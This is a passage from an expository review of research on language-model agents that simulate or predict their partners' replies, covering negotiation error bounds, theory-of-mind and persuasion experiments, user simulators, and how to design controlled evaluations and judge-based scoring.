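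This is similar to the way Cross and colleagues' agent tested its hypotheses, except that a free-text prediction can be partly right, so the similarity score matters. "I'd love to come" and "I'd love to come, but I can't" share most of their words but call for different responses. Some replies also fit more than one explanation. For example, "Sorry, I can't" could come from a busy colleague or one who dislikes parties.

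The method tests the agent's prediction only for the message it sent. If an agent simulates replies to five drafts and sends one, it never learns how its partner would have answered the other four. Liu and colleagues' optimistic partner model is meant to reduce this problem.

While building their test conversations, Yang and colleagues also found that language models had trouble expressing unusual personal beliefs and drifted towards common-sense ones, so the researchers had the model generate some beliefs with the opposite meaning. The same tendency could make a partner model simulate a typical person instead of the agent's actual partner.

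### How much can a wrong prediction cost?

Under Liu and colleagues' theorem, the error in a plan's simulated value is at most the sum of the prediction errors at the partner's remaining turns. Their negotiations last up to ten turns, so the partner has at most five. With an error of 0.05 at each, the limit is 0.25 of the payoff range, or 5 of the 20 points at stake in their sale.

Errors add up over the conversation. With an error of 0.05, we can pair the real and simulated conversations so that the partners give the same reply at least 95% of the time at each turn. All five replies then match at least 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. In the other 23%, the payoffs differ by at most 1, so the total error is at most about 0.23, just inside the theorem's simpler limit of 0.25.

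An agent uses these values to choose between messages, and a wrong choice can reduce its payoff by more than the error in either value. Suppose two messages make the same final offer in different words. A deal is worth 1 to the agent and no deal is worth 0.

| Message | True chance of acceptance | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Each prediction is wrong by 0.10. The agent sends B because B has the higher predicted value, and loses 0.60 − 0.41 = 0.19 compared with sending A.

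Liu and colleagues' theorem also limits how much worse than the best possible play an agent can do if it plays as well as possible against the partner model. The limit is the sum of the errors. In the example, the partner has one turn and the error is 0.10 whichever message the agent sends, so the theorem's conditions hold and the loss should be at most 0.10. The actual loss is 0.19, so the stated limit is too low.

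The mistake is in the last step of the proof. That step correctly limits the gap between the best predicted value (0.51) and the best true value (0.60) to the sum of the errors, but it omits the gap between the chosen message's predicted value (0.51) and its true value (0.41). Each gap can be as large as the sum of the errors, so the correct general limit on the loss is twice that sum. With five partner turns and an error of 0.05 at each, the agent could lose up to 0.50 of the payoff range, not 0.25. The broader conclusion, that the possible loss grows in proportion to the errors, still holds.

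This is a worst case, and the direction of the errors matters a lot. If the partner model had overstated both values by 0.10, the predictions would have been 0.70 and 0.51, and the agent would have correctly chosen A. An optimistic partner model therefore does no harm to the choice between drafts if it is equally optimistic about all of them. But when the partner has already made an offer, the agent knows exactly what accepting is worth, so an optimistic model may lead it to reject the offer for a better deal that isn't available.

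An agent that picks the draft with the highest predicted value also tends to pick drafts that the partner model happens to overrate. If five drafts are equally good and their predicted values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the chosen draft's predicted value will be about 0.12 too high on average. With ten drafts, it will be about 0.15 too high. So a partner model that is accurate on average can still be too optimistic about the messages the agent sends. Liu and colleagues checked whether the partner model ranks the same draft first as the real partner would, which is more informative than measuring the model's average error.

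### Predicting without adapting

An accurate prediction helps only if the agent acts on it. GPT-4 could predict the alternating player's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but still chose its own favourite option every time. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They argue that most tests of language models measure only prediction because they are based on tests for people. A language model that can predict someone's behaviour may not use that prediction, though we assume a person would.

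Prediction is measured by how often the model correctly names the partner's next move. Adaptation is measured by regret, which here means how much less the agent earned than it could have with the best possible strategy against that partner.

Their first experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that answers "rock" with "paper" every time has no regret, and one that chooses at random has an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers prompted the models separately for moves and for predictions. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own prediction.

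| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock, Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but played hardly better than chance. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have earned about 95 points in 100 rounds instead of about 3. Mixing the three moves evenly is the safest strategy against a clever opponent, but it gains nothing against one that always plays rock.

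In all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted less accurately than the base version but had lower regret. Riemer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it better at decisions but takes it further from its original task of predicting what comes next. The differences in regret are small compared with their confidence intervals, so this evidence is only suggestive.

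The gap between the last two columns shows how much an agent could gain if ordinary code turned its forecasts into moves, as in reply simulation. Foresee and Act leaves that step to the model.

The experiment is less informative about theory of mind in general. The partner always plays the same move, so it is easy to predict after the first round. The learning program adapted well by tracking which moves succeeded, so low regret doesn't prove that an agent is modeling its partner. The game is also purely competitive, and all the language models in the table are old. Riemer and colleagues note that Llama 3 does better, and many current models reason before they choose a move.

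The same paper proposes checking whether a game requires adaptation by finding the best strategy for one partner and using it with another. In this game, the best response to "always rock" loses every round to "always scissors". Averaged over all pairs of these one-move partners, the regret is 1 point per round, the same as for random play. If one strategy were best with every partner, the regret would be zero, and a high score would not be evidence of adaptation.

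### Choosing an action for someone with limited knowledge

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a model could choose the right action after an indirect request. They used Concordia, a program in which language models play characters and a language model acting as "game master" works out the effects of their actions. In one story, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. The question is normally a request, but if both people know about the handle, and each knows that the other does, the speaker probably wants to know whether the window will still open.

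The researchers wrote five versions of each story.

| Who knows about the handle | Does the story state what each knows about the other's knowledge? | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Listener only | No | Explain that the window can't be opened |
| Speaker only | No | Try to open it |
| Both | No | Explain that the window can't be opened |
| Listener only | Yes | Explain that the window can't be opened |
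| Both | Yes | Answer the question literally |

The 200 simulations included stories with irony and stories with indirect suggestions, refusals and threats. The model chose the listener's action from four options. Its accuracy, shown only in charts, was low in every version, and stating what the other person knew did not clearly improve it. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model failed to reason about beliefs. They sometimes call it GPT-4, but they used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

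The results don't fully support that conclusion. In the first three versions, the listener can work out the expected response from what it knows about the handle, without considering the speaker's beliefs. If the model also fails there, the problem may be simpler than a failure to track beliefs. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, because "the handle is broken" would be a sensible reply whenever the listener knows that it is. The study didn't give people the same choices, so we can't tell how many would pick the expected answers.

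The study is still relevant to reply simulation because a partner model also has to choose what someone with limited knowledge would do. It also shows that the harness, the code around the model, can lose information. The game master summarised each action before working out its effects, and the summary sometimes left out an important belief. In one story, the model's reasoning included the belief that another character had noticed the player's sister, but the summary omitted it, so the next step did not take it into account. An agent that passes summaries between its partner model and the model that writes its messages could fail in the same way.

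### Asking before persuading

An agent often has to find out what its partner knows and wants before it can predict the partner's reply. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) created a persuasion game called MindGames to test this. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean working out how to change someone's beliefs so that the person acts differently.

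A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. To win, the persuader has to get the target to choose a particular proposal by revealing some of the effects it doesn't know. For example, the target may switch from proposal C to proposal A if it learns that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C makes AI systems less safe. If it also learns all the advantages of proposal B, it will choose B instead.

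The target is a program that always chooses the best proposal according to its own values and the facts it has. The persuader can see those values and facts from the start in the "revealed" version, but has to ask the target for them in the "hidden" version. A persuader that shares facts at random wins at most about 7.5% of games.

The researchers tested 124 people and several models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, with about 200 games per version for each. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), added a newer OpenAI model, o3.

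| Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10% or 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The text of the 2025 paper gives o1-preview's win rate in the hidden version only through comparisons with other results, and these imply two different figures. Either way, the rate was significantly below the human rate and not significantly above 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of chance. o3 did no better in the hidden version, although it won about three times as often as people in the revealed version. o3 was released in April 2025, so current models may do better.

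The models predicted the target's responses well when they could see its knowledge and values. In the hidden version, where they couldn't, the models asked about all the relevant knowledge and values in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, but the models' success rate barely rose with extra turns. In the follow-up, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per hidden game, and people revealed 2.5.

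Moore and colleagues also tested changes to the instructions, running 20 games for each. After seeing an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of hidden games. When it had to choose explicitly between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%, about the same as in the revealed version. So o1-preview could use the answers to its questions, but it rarely asked under the original instructions. Models without extended reasoning also asked more questions after these changes, but they didn't win more often.

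These results are some evidence that o1-preview can model other minds but doesn't notice when it needs more information. In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or the target's unhelpful manner could also explain the gap.

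Reply simulation wouldn't automatically solve this problem. A question brings no immediate reward, so the simulation shows its value only if the rollout continues until the agent uses the answer. In Liu and colleagues' loop, the agent's later simulated messages come from its ordinary policy. If that policy ignores the answers, as the weaker models did, questions will look worthless in the simulation too. The partner model would also have to try different values for the target across rollouts, because asking has no benefit if the agent treats them as already known.

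In the follow-up's second experiment, people played the target, with values the researchers assigned them. o3 now succeeded in 51% of hidden games and human persuaders in 34%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. o3's lead in the revealed version was. The researchers had excluded 182 of the 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit its assigned values, which left only about 40 hidden games for each kind of persuader.

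o3 succeeded 6% of the time with the program and 51% of the time with people. People may volunteer information that the program gives only when asked, and they can respond to rhetoric, which the program ignores. Persuading them is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood what they know or want. It is also no evidence of cooperation, because the persuader wins by steering the target away from the proposal the target would prefer if it knew all the facts.

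## Does the benefit reach human partners?

In the hidden version of Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 did far better with people than with a program, so we may learn little about one kind of partner from results with another. Some experiments with people measure how well the person and the agent did at a task, while others ask people which agent they preferred or whether they felt understood. Akata and colleagues' participants scored more points in one of two games when the agent predicted their moves, but performance doesn't always improve when people like an agent more or feel better understood.

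### Feeling understood without scoring more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people make burgers with an agent in a version of Overcooked. The theory of mind is "mutual" because each cook tries to work out what the other is doing. The cooks could block each other in the kitchen's narrow aisles. The three kinds of burger shared ingredients, so a cook who picked up bread could be making any of them. Each burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a missed order subtracted 10.

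The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, which was too slow to choose every step in real time. Ordinary code did the routine cooking, and the model could change the plan every 25 time steps. One version of the agent also had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps, the module read the history of the game and wrote a short note on the person's habits (such as whether they dealt with urgent orders first) and on how the agent should adapt. The model used this note to plan and to write messages, but it did not simulate the person's replies.

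The researchers recruited 80 people at a university and kept the data from 68. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, without knowing which version had the module. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by who could send messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons with fixed phrases, while the agent wrote its own. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

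| Who could send messages | People | Score without the module | Score with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Across all 68 people, the module lowered the average score by about 0.2 points, which is negligible when a beef burger is worth 20. But when the agent had the module, people agreed about a third of a standard deviation more strongly that it understood them. They also felt that they understood the agent slightly better.

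The participants' comments suggest why. Many felt understood when the agent did something that complemented their own work instead of repeating it. If both cooks head for the lettuce, for example, the agent with the module switches to cooking the beef, whereas without the module the person has to switch. The team produces the same burger either way. With the module, the agent did about 2 percentage points more of the necessary work, and the people who could send messages found the game easier. The agent still made mistakes that had little to do with its partner, such as neglecting urgent orders, and these may have kept the score down.

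A program that can't adapt should benefit more from an adaptable partner. In ten games with a rule-based teammate, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the scores varied so much that a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

Teams scored lowest when both cooks could send messages, and the effect of communication was statistically significant. Participants said messages distracted them while they were cooking. But most people sent less than one message per game, so the effort of sending them probably explains little of the difference. Each group also contained different people, only 16 to 18 of them, so some groups may have had better players by chance.

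GPT-4o mini is now an old model, and a faster, more capable one might raise the team's score. Experimenters would still need to measure the score directly, because people can feel better understood even when the score stays the same.

### Which replies do people prefer?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to talk to an assistant about a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked replies from several versions of either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing which version had written which reply. One version was prompted to think ahead about how the situation might develop, and another to take the user's perspective. Others had extra training on theory-of-mind questions.

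People showed no significant preference for any version of either model (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). When they ranked four versions of GPT-4o, the two prompted versions had average positions of 2.43 and 2.48, and the ordinary model had 2.53.

The same prompts did better on a benchmark of mental-health counselling conversations. GPT-4o's empathy score rose significantly, from 6.52 to 6.85 with the prompt to think ahead and to 6.91 with the prompt to take the user's perspective. So an empathy score can rise by an amount that the people in the conversation don't notice. When Gong and colleagues tested the techniques with simulated users on maths, coding and document editing, none brought a significant improvement.

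An important limit of the experiment with people is that participants compared single replies. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the participant had ranked first, whichever version wrote it. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect whether a version gradually came to understand a participant over a long conversation.

### Choosing a message with a simulated audience

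An agent can also help a person write to somebody else. Explore-Generate-Simulate, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023 for their work on simulated audiences, uses GPT-4 to do this. The user describes a situation and a goal, such as getting a discount on a handmade vase. The system then works in three steps:

1. **Explore.** The model writes three pieces of conventional advice and one "unorthodox" piece.
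2. **Generate.** It writes three messages for each piece of advice and for each pair of pieces. Four single pieces and six pairs give 30 messages.
3. **Simulate.** It lists the people whose reactions matter and gives each a weight. Playing each of these people in turn, it compares the messages two at a time. A message gets 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the system chooses the one with the highest weighted total.

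Thirty messages make 435 pairs. In the experiments, the model compared each pair three times for each audience member, making 1,305 comparisons per member.

The researchers tested the system on eight invented scenarios, including a statement to the press after a plane crash and an argument between a married couple. They recruited 652 people in the UK to rate how each message would affect the writer's goal, from 0 (very badly) through 5 (no effect) to 10 (very well). Counting each scenario once, the system's chosen messages averaged 6.42, compared with 5.60 for messages that GPT-4 wrote when asked directly and 5.88 when it reasoned step by step first. The published averages of 6.44, 5.50 and 5.89 count the vase scenario twice. In the paper's table, the system scored lower than the direct request in two scenarios, a barista's chat with a customer and a dating profile, although the researchers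 wrote that it scored higher in every one.

Most of the gain seems to come from the simulated audience. The 30 messages averaged only 5.72, hardly better than what GPT-4 wrote when asked directly, so picking one at random would have brought little benefit. But the researchers compared the audience's choice only with a random one. GPT-4 might have chosen just as well by judging the messages itself, without simulating an audience.

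The simulated audience was also unreliable. It agreed with the human raters on 78% of pairs in a scenario about sharing secrets, but on only 41% for the dating profile and 43% for a white lie told on a date, both below the 50% expected by chance. In the vase scenario, it chose a message that offered to promote the artisan on social media in return for a discount. The raters gave messages with this offer an average score of 5.56, compared with 6.20 for those without it.

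The raters weren't the recipients, either. Someone who imagines giving a discount doesn't lose money, as the artisan would. A husband who reads an apology may remember hearing the same one last month. Recipients can also reply, and a message that makes a good first impression may lead to a question the writer can't handle. The ratings therefore measure how effective a message looks to other people. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to send some recipients the chosen message and others a random one, then record what they do.

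A model newer than GPT-4 may simulate these audiences more accurately. That would improve the system's choices, but this test would still be necessary.

### Working out what a person wants

An agent has to understand what a person is trying to do before it can predict their reaction. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person, called the principal, wants one of the gems and gives the agent an instruction.

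In one scenario, the principal walks left, stops beside a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" The agent can infer from this movement that the principal wants the gem behind that door. A yellow door also blocks the way to the gem, so the agent should bring both the red and yellow keys. If the agent takes the request literally, it brings only the red key, and the principal gets stuck at the yellow door.

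Eight of the 20 scenarios give clear instructions, six leave out something important and six are ambiguous. The researchers scored whether the agent identified the principal's goal and how efficiently it planned and acted. They also had 52 people do the task in the agent's place.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as these people when the prompt included seven worked examples. However, the models had more help in this comparison, because the people received only general information and two walkthroughs, the same as a second version of the agent. Both models are also now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models compare with people.

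The study measures team performance, but the principal (the partner receiving help) was simulated, not human. The agent also didn't simulate the principal's replies. Doing so could have helped, because a good partner model would predict that a principal with only the red key will soon ask for the yellow one.

### Training with simulated users

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft before showing it to them. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, with at most three revisions. Foresee and Act, by contrast, sends its revised message without checking it.

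The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, learned from conversations with a larger Qwen3 model that played the user. One advantage over learning from people is that the researchers could also generate the simulated user's replies to drafts the assistant discarded.

The assistant solved 79.6% of maths problems. An assistant without the loop, trained on the same reward and with the same limit on generated text, solved 74.1%. Training the assistant to predict replies also reduced the number of replies it needed from the user, by 8% in coding tasks and 17% in writing tasks, compared with an assistant that used the same loop without this training.

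Zeng and colleagues used the same simulator to play the user in training and in the tests. The rules for judging whether a predicted reply sounds satisfied also come from phrases in the simulator's replies. The researchers say the most important next step is a study with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in who played the user. One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They had 283 people compare the resulting assistants, and also tested the assistants on WildBench, an automated test based on real conversations.

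| User simulator in training | Win rate over the original assistant, judged by people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

The assistant that trained with the role-playing model got better at satisfying that model, but people liked it no more than the original. The other assistant was clearly better with people, but its advantage with them was 8.1 points above an even split, compared with 18.4 on WildBench.

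Making the role-playing model more realistic, for instance by telling it to be impatient, raised the WildBench win rate to 61.3%. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. Role-playing models seem to lack information about how people behave, and a more capable model doesn't supply it by itself.

The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding. If the same is true of Zeng and colleagues' assistant, its gains in maths may carry over to people better than its gains in writing.

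*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people, pushed back less, and often rated the agent higher.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

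An agent that simulates replies during a real conversation will probably have the same problems, because its partner model is a simulated user. If that model is too agreeable, the agent will expect people to accept messages they would actually reject, much as a model that writes both sides of a negotiation always reaches a deal. If the partner model predicts some groups of people less accurately than others, the agent will choose worse messages for those groups.

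## How can a gain be traced to modelling the partner?

Many experiments so far have compared an agent that models its partner with one that simply acts, so a gain could also come from extra text, choosing among drafts or a reminder of the agent's goal.

### Seven conditions

A better experiment would keep the language model, scenarios and partners the same and change only what the model does before it sends a message. The table lists seven conditions, one of which has two versions. The scores are made up to show how to read the results.

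| Condition | What the agent does | What a comparison with full simulation tests | Imaginary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Writes one message and sends it | The total gain | 5.0 |
| Private reasoning | Reasons about its own plans, using as many tokens as full simulation | Whether extra computation explains the gain | 5.5 |
| Scored drafts | Writes several drafts and has a model pick one, without simulated replies | Whether having a choice of drafts explains it | 5.8 |
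| Written mental state | Notes what the partner believes and wants, then writes one message | Whether thinking about the partner is enough | 5.7 |
| Full reply simulation | Simulates a reply to each draft and sends the best draft | – | 6.4 |
| Control replies: shuffled | Sees each draft with the reply to a different draft | Whether the replies have to fit the drafts | 5.5 |
| Control replies: wrong partner | Simulates a different partner's reply to each draft | Whether the agent has to know this partner | 6.1 |
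| Copy of the partner | Gets a reply to each draft from a copy of the real partner | How much better prediction could still add | 6.9 |

With these scores, full simulation beats direct action by 1.4 points. Choosing among scored drafts accounts for 0.8 of those points. Simulating the wrong partner adds 0.3, which probably comes from general knowledge of how people respond to messages. Only the last 0.3 depends on knowing this particular partner. An experimenter who ran only direct action and full simulation might credit all 1.4 points to theory of mind.

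Private reasoning is a compute-matched baseline: it uses as many tokens or model calls as the full method but doesn't simulate the partner. The agent with scored drafts should get the same budget, which it could use to write more drafts or score each one several times. To match the budgets, experimenters have to count every token, including those from the partner model and the scoring model. Raising the reasoning limit isn't enough, because a model may stop long before reaching it.

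A model may also predict the partner's replies without being prompted to. Liu and colleagues' scoring-only method prompts the model to reason step by step about which draft will get the best outcome, and the obvious way to do that is to predict how the other side will respond. If scored drafts do nearly as well as full simulation, predicting replies may still be useful, but the model may not need a separate partner model to do it. Reading the model's reasoning would help to show whether it predicted replies while scoring.

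Shuffled replies, used as a control, can be nonsense, such as "Yes, 50 is fine" after an offer of 54. If the nonsense confuses the agent, full simulation will look better than it should, much as Jing and colleagues' planner looked better next to one that expected random moves. Experimenters can check for this by adding a baseline that picks which draft to send at random. If the agent with shuffled replies does worse than this baseline, the replies are hurting its performance.

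Using replies from the wrong partner is usually a fairer control because those replies make sense. It works only if the agent should send the two partners different messages. For example, it would work with a seller who accepts 48 and one who holds out for 55, but not with two sellers who both accept 50.

Experimenters can copy a partner that is a program or a language model, along with its private information and its memory of the conversation, but they can't copy a human partner. Liu and colleagues used the real partner in this way to check which draft it would rank first, but they compared rankings, not payoffs. A copy of a language model may still answer the same message differently from the original, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The agent is also limited to its own drafts, so its score when it tests them on a copy shows roughly how much better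 prediction could help this agent, not the best that any agent could do.

### Which partners?

Self-play, in which an agent meets copies of itself, is simple to run but makes prediction look too easy. It also gives the new method to both sides at once, whereas in cross-play experimenters can give it to only one side and measure the effect on both.

Liu and colleagues also tested their agent against more sophisticated partners. Some used the same simulation method. Others learned between episodes from a critic's advice, from a selection of good and bad past experiences, or by guessing the other side's private cost or budget. The simulating agent did better than all three kinds of learning partner, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on a passive partner.

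Tests should also pair agents with partners that their developers didn't use while building them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest designed to do this. It ran in 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and used Concordia, the same program as Lombardi and Lenci's study of indirect requests. All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the code around it, so no team could win by using a stronger model.

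The contest had five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose which pub to go to, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

Teams could practise on public versions of these. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, with different times, places and group sizes, and with players the teams had never met. These players followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Some scenarios included players who offered no opportunity to cooperate, to test whether the agents could adapt.

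Each scenario used one of two modes. In "resident" mode, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which tested whether their cooperation would survive a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others already behaved. The second mode is the better test of a partner model, because the agent can't succeed just by being predictable to its own copies. Finally, the best agents played each other. (The contest report says in one place that there were five of these finalists and in another that there were six.)

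The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted the agents too closely to those scenarios. Developers could easily make the same mistake if they adjust a partner model's prompt until it works well with a few test partners.

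In a statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues found that the top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. Simulated replies might well improve this skill, but the contest can't show whether they do, because the entries differed in many ways at once, including how many times they called the model. The set-up would still suit the seven conditions, because experimenters could keep the model, partners and scenarios fixed and change only the code.

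In a social dilemma, the partners should include one that always defects and one that rewards cooperation but retaliates against defection. An agent that has only become kinder will cooperate with both, and one that has only become more selfish will defect against both. An agent that makes good use of a partner model should cooperate with the retaliating partner and protect itself from the one that always defects. Adding a partner that always cooperates shows whether the agent exploits others when they won't retaliate.

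### Whose gain, and at what cost?

Suppose a buyer and a seller have 20 points to divide if they agree on a price, as in Liu and colleagues' sale. The table shows two hypothetical ways simulation could help the buyer.

| Buyer's method | Negotiations with a deal | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 70% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Simulation that finds lower prices | 70% | 9.8 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
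| Simulation that avoids failed negotiations | 95% | 9.8 | 9.2 | 19.0 |

The buyer's payoff is the same in both cases, but the joint payoff and the agreement rate differ. Neither of these two measures is enough by itself. A buyer that accepted every demand would always reach a deal but might earn almost nothing.

Experimenters need to measure exploitation separately. In a social dilemma, they can count how often the agent defects while its partner cooperates, and how often the reverse happens. In a negotiation or conversation, they can record the agent's false statements and check whether the partner ends up worse off than it would with an agent that doesn't simulate replies before acting.

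Evaluations should measure both token use and delay. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulations for different drafts can run in parallel, so more drafts need not mean a much longer wait, though the developer still has to pay for the extra tokens.

### Can a model judge measure the gain?

Results from open conversation are only as reliable as the model that scores them. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge when they created SOTOPIA. They recruited people to score 200 conversations on the seven scales, gave GPT-4 the same instructions, and measured the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the people's averages. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly.

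| Scale | Correlation when a model played the character | Correlation when a person played the character |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | – |

The goal score has the best support, but its correlation of 0.71 means that GPT-4's scores account for only about half of the variation in people's scores. This is partly because people also disagree with each other, with agreement between raters of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The knowledge score has much weaker support, which matters because studies such as ToMAgent average it with the goal and relationship scores.

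When GPT-4's scores differed from people's, they were more often higher, especially for keeping secrets and following social rules. This bias doesn't affect a comparison between conditions if it raises all their scores equally. But on most scales, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's depended on whether a person or a model played the character, so the judge's errors may depend on how a message is written. In these conversations, GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn when it played a character, and people averaged 16.8. If simulation leads an agent to choose longer messages and the judge scores longer messages higher, the agent's score will rise even if the conversation goes no better.

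These correlations are for GPT-4 in 2023, and newer judges may be better. Hwang and colleagues asked people to check the reasons GPT-5-mini gave for its scores, and the people accepted about 93% of them. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's own scores, because people can accept a sensible-sounding reason for a score they would not have given themselves. The study's other three judges gave scores that correlated positively with GPT-5-mini's, but they could share some of its biases.

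A judge can also be better at comparing averages than at comparing individual cases. In the study that introduced Foresee and Act, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well several models summarised what each character in a story had seen. On 24 summaries, GPT-5's ratings matched people's on which of two summaries was better only 70% of the time, but both sets of ratings put the models in the same order. This suggests that a judge of simulated replies might be good enough to compare two agents over hundreds of conversations but too unreliable to choose between two drafts.

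The risk is greater when one judge both selects the messages and grades the results. Suppose an agent writes five equally good drafts, and the judge's consistent but irrelevant biases make its scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The top-scoring draft will score about 0.58 points above the average draft. If these biases affect the judge's grade for the conversation equally, the agent will appear to gain 0.58 points without improving.

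Hwang and colleagues reduced this risk by using Gemini Flash to select training examples and GPT-5-mini to grade the final conversations. Baruch and colleagues' counselling study used GPT-3.5 for both. Using two judges doesn't fully remove the risk, because models trained on similar text may have similar preferences. Experimenters should also have people rate a random sample of conversations from each condition, without telling them which condition each conversation came from.

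### Prompts and familiar games

A small change in a prompt can affect a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to modelling the partner. In Gunal and colleagues' tournaments, for example, only the theory-of-mind prompt called the other player an "opponent". Experimenters can write several versions of the prompt for each condition and check whether the gain appears with all of them.

Zhou and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind on their structured notes about what each character in a story sees and does. On 100 questions about the characters' beliefs, GPT-4o scored 85% without the notes, 88% with the notes in JSON (a standard data format) and 89% with the same notes as a bullet list. For o1, the scores were 88%, 91% and 92%. The format apparently made little difference, so the content of the notes probably explains most of any benefit. However, a gain of three or four questions in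 100 could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues changed the seller's cost in a bargaining game from 40, the value used in an earlier study, to 43, and the buyer's budget from 60 to 63. They did this because they found that numbers that aren't multiples of five made the game harder. One possible reason is that 50, halfway between 40 and 60, is an obvious price to settle on. An agent that proposes it may seem to understand its partner when it has only picked a round number.

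Training data probably also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the Battle of the Sexes. A model that recognises a game may repeat a textbook answer without modelling its partner. One test keeps the familiar story but changes the payoffs. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma pays 6 instead of the usual 3, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A model that still defects when it predicts that its partner will cooperate is probably responding to the story rather than the payoffs.

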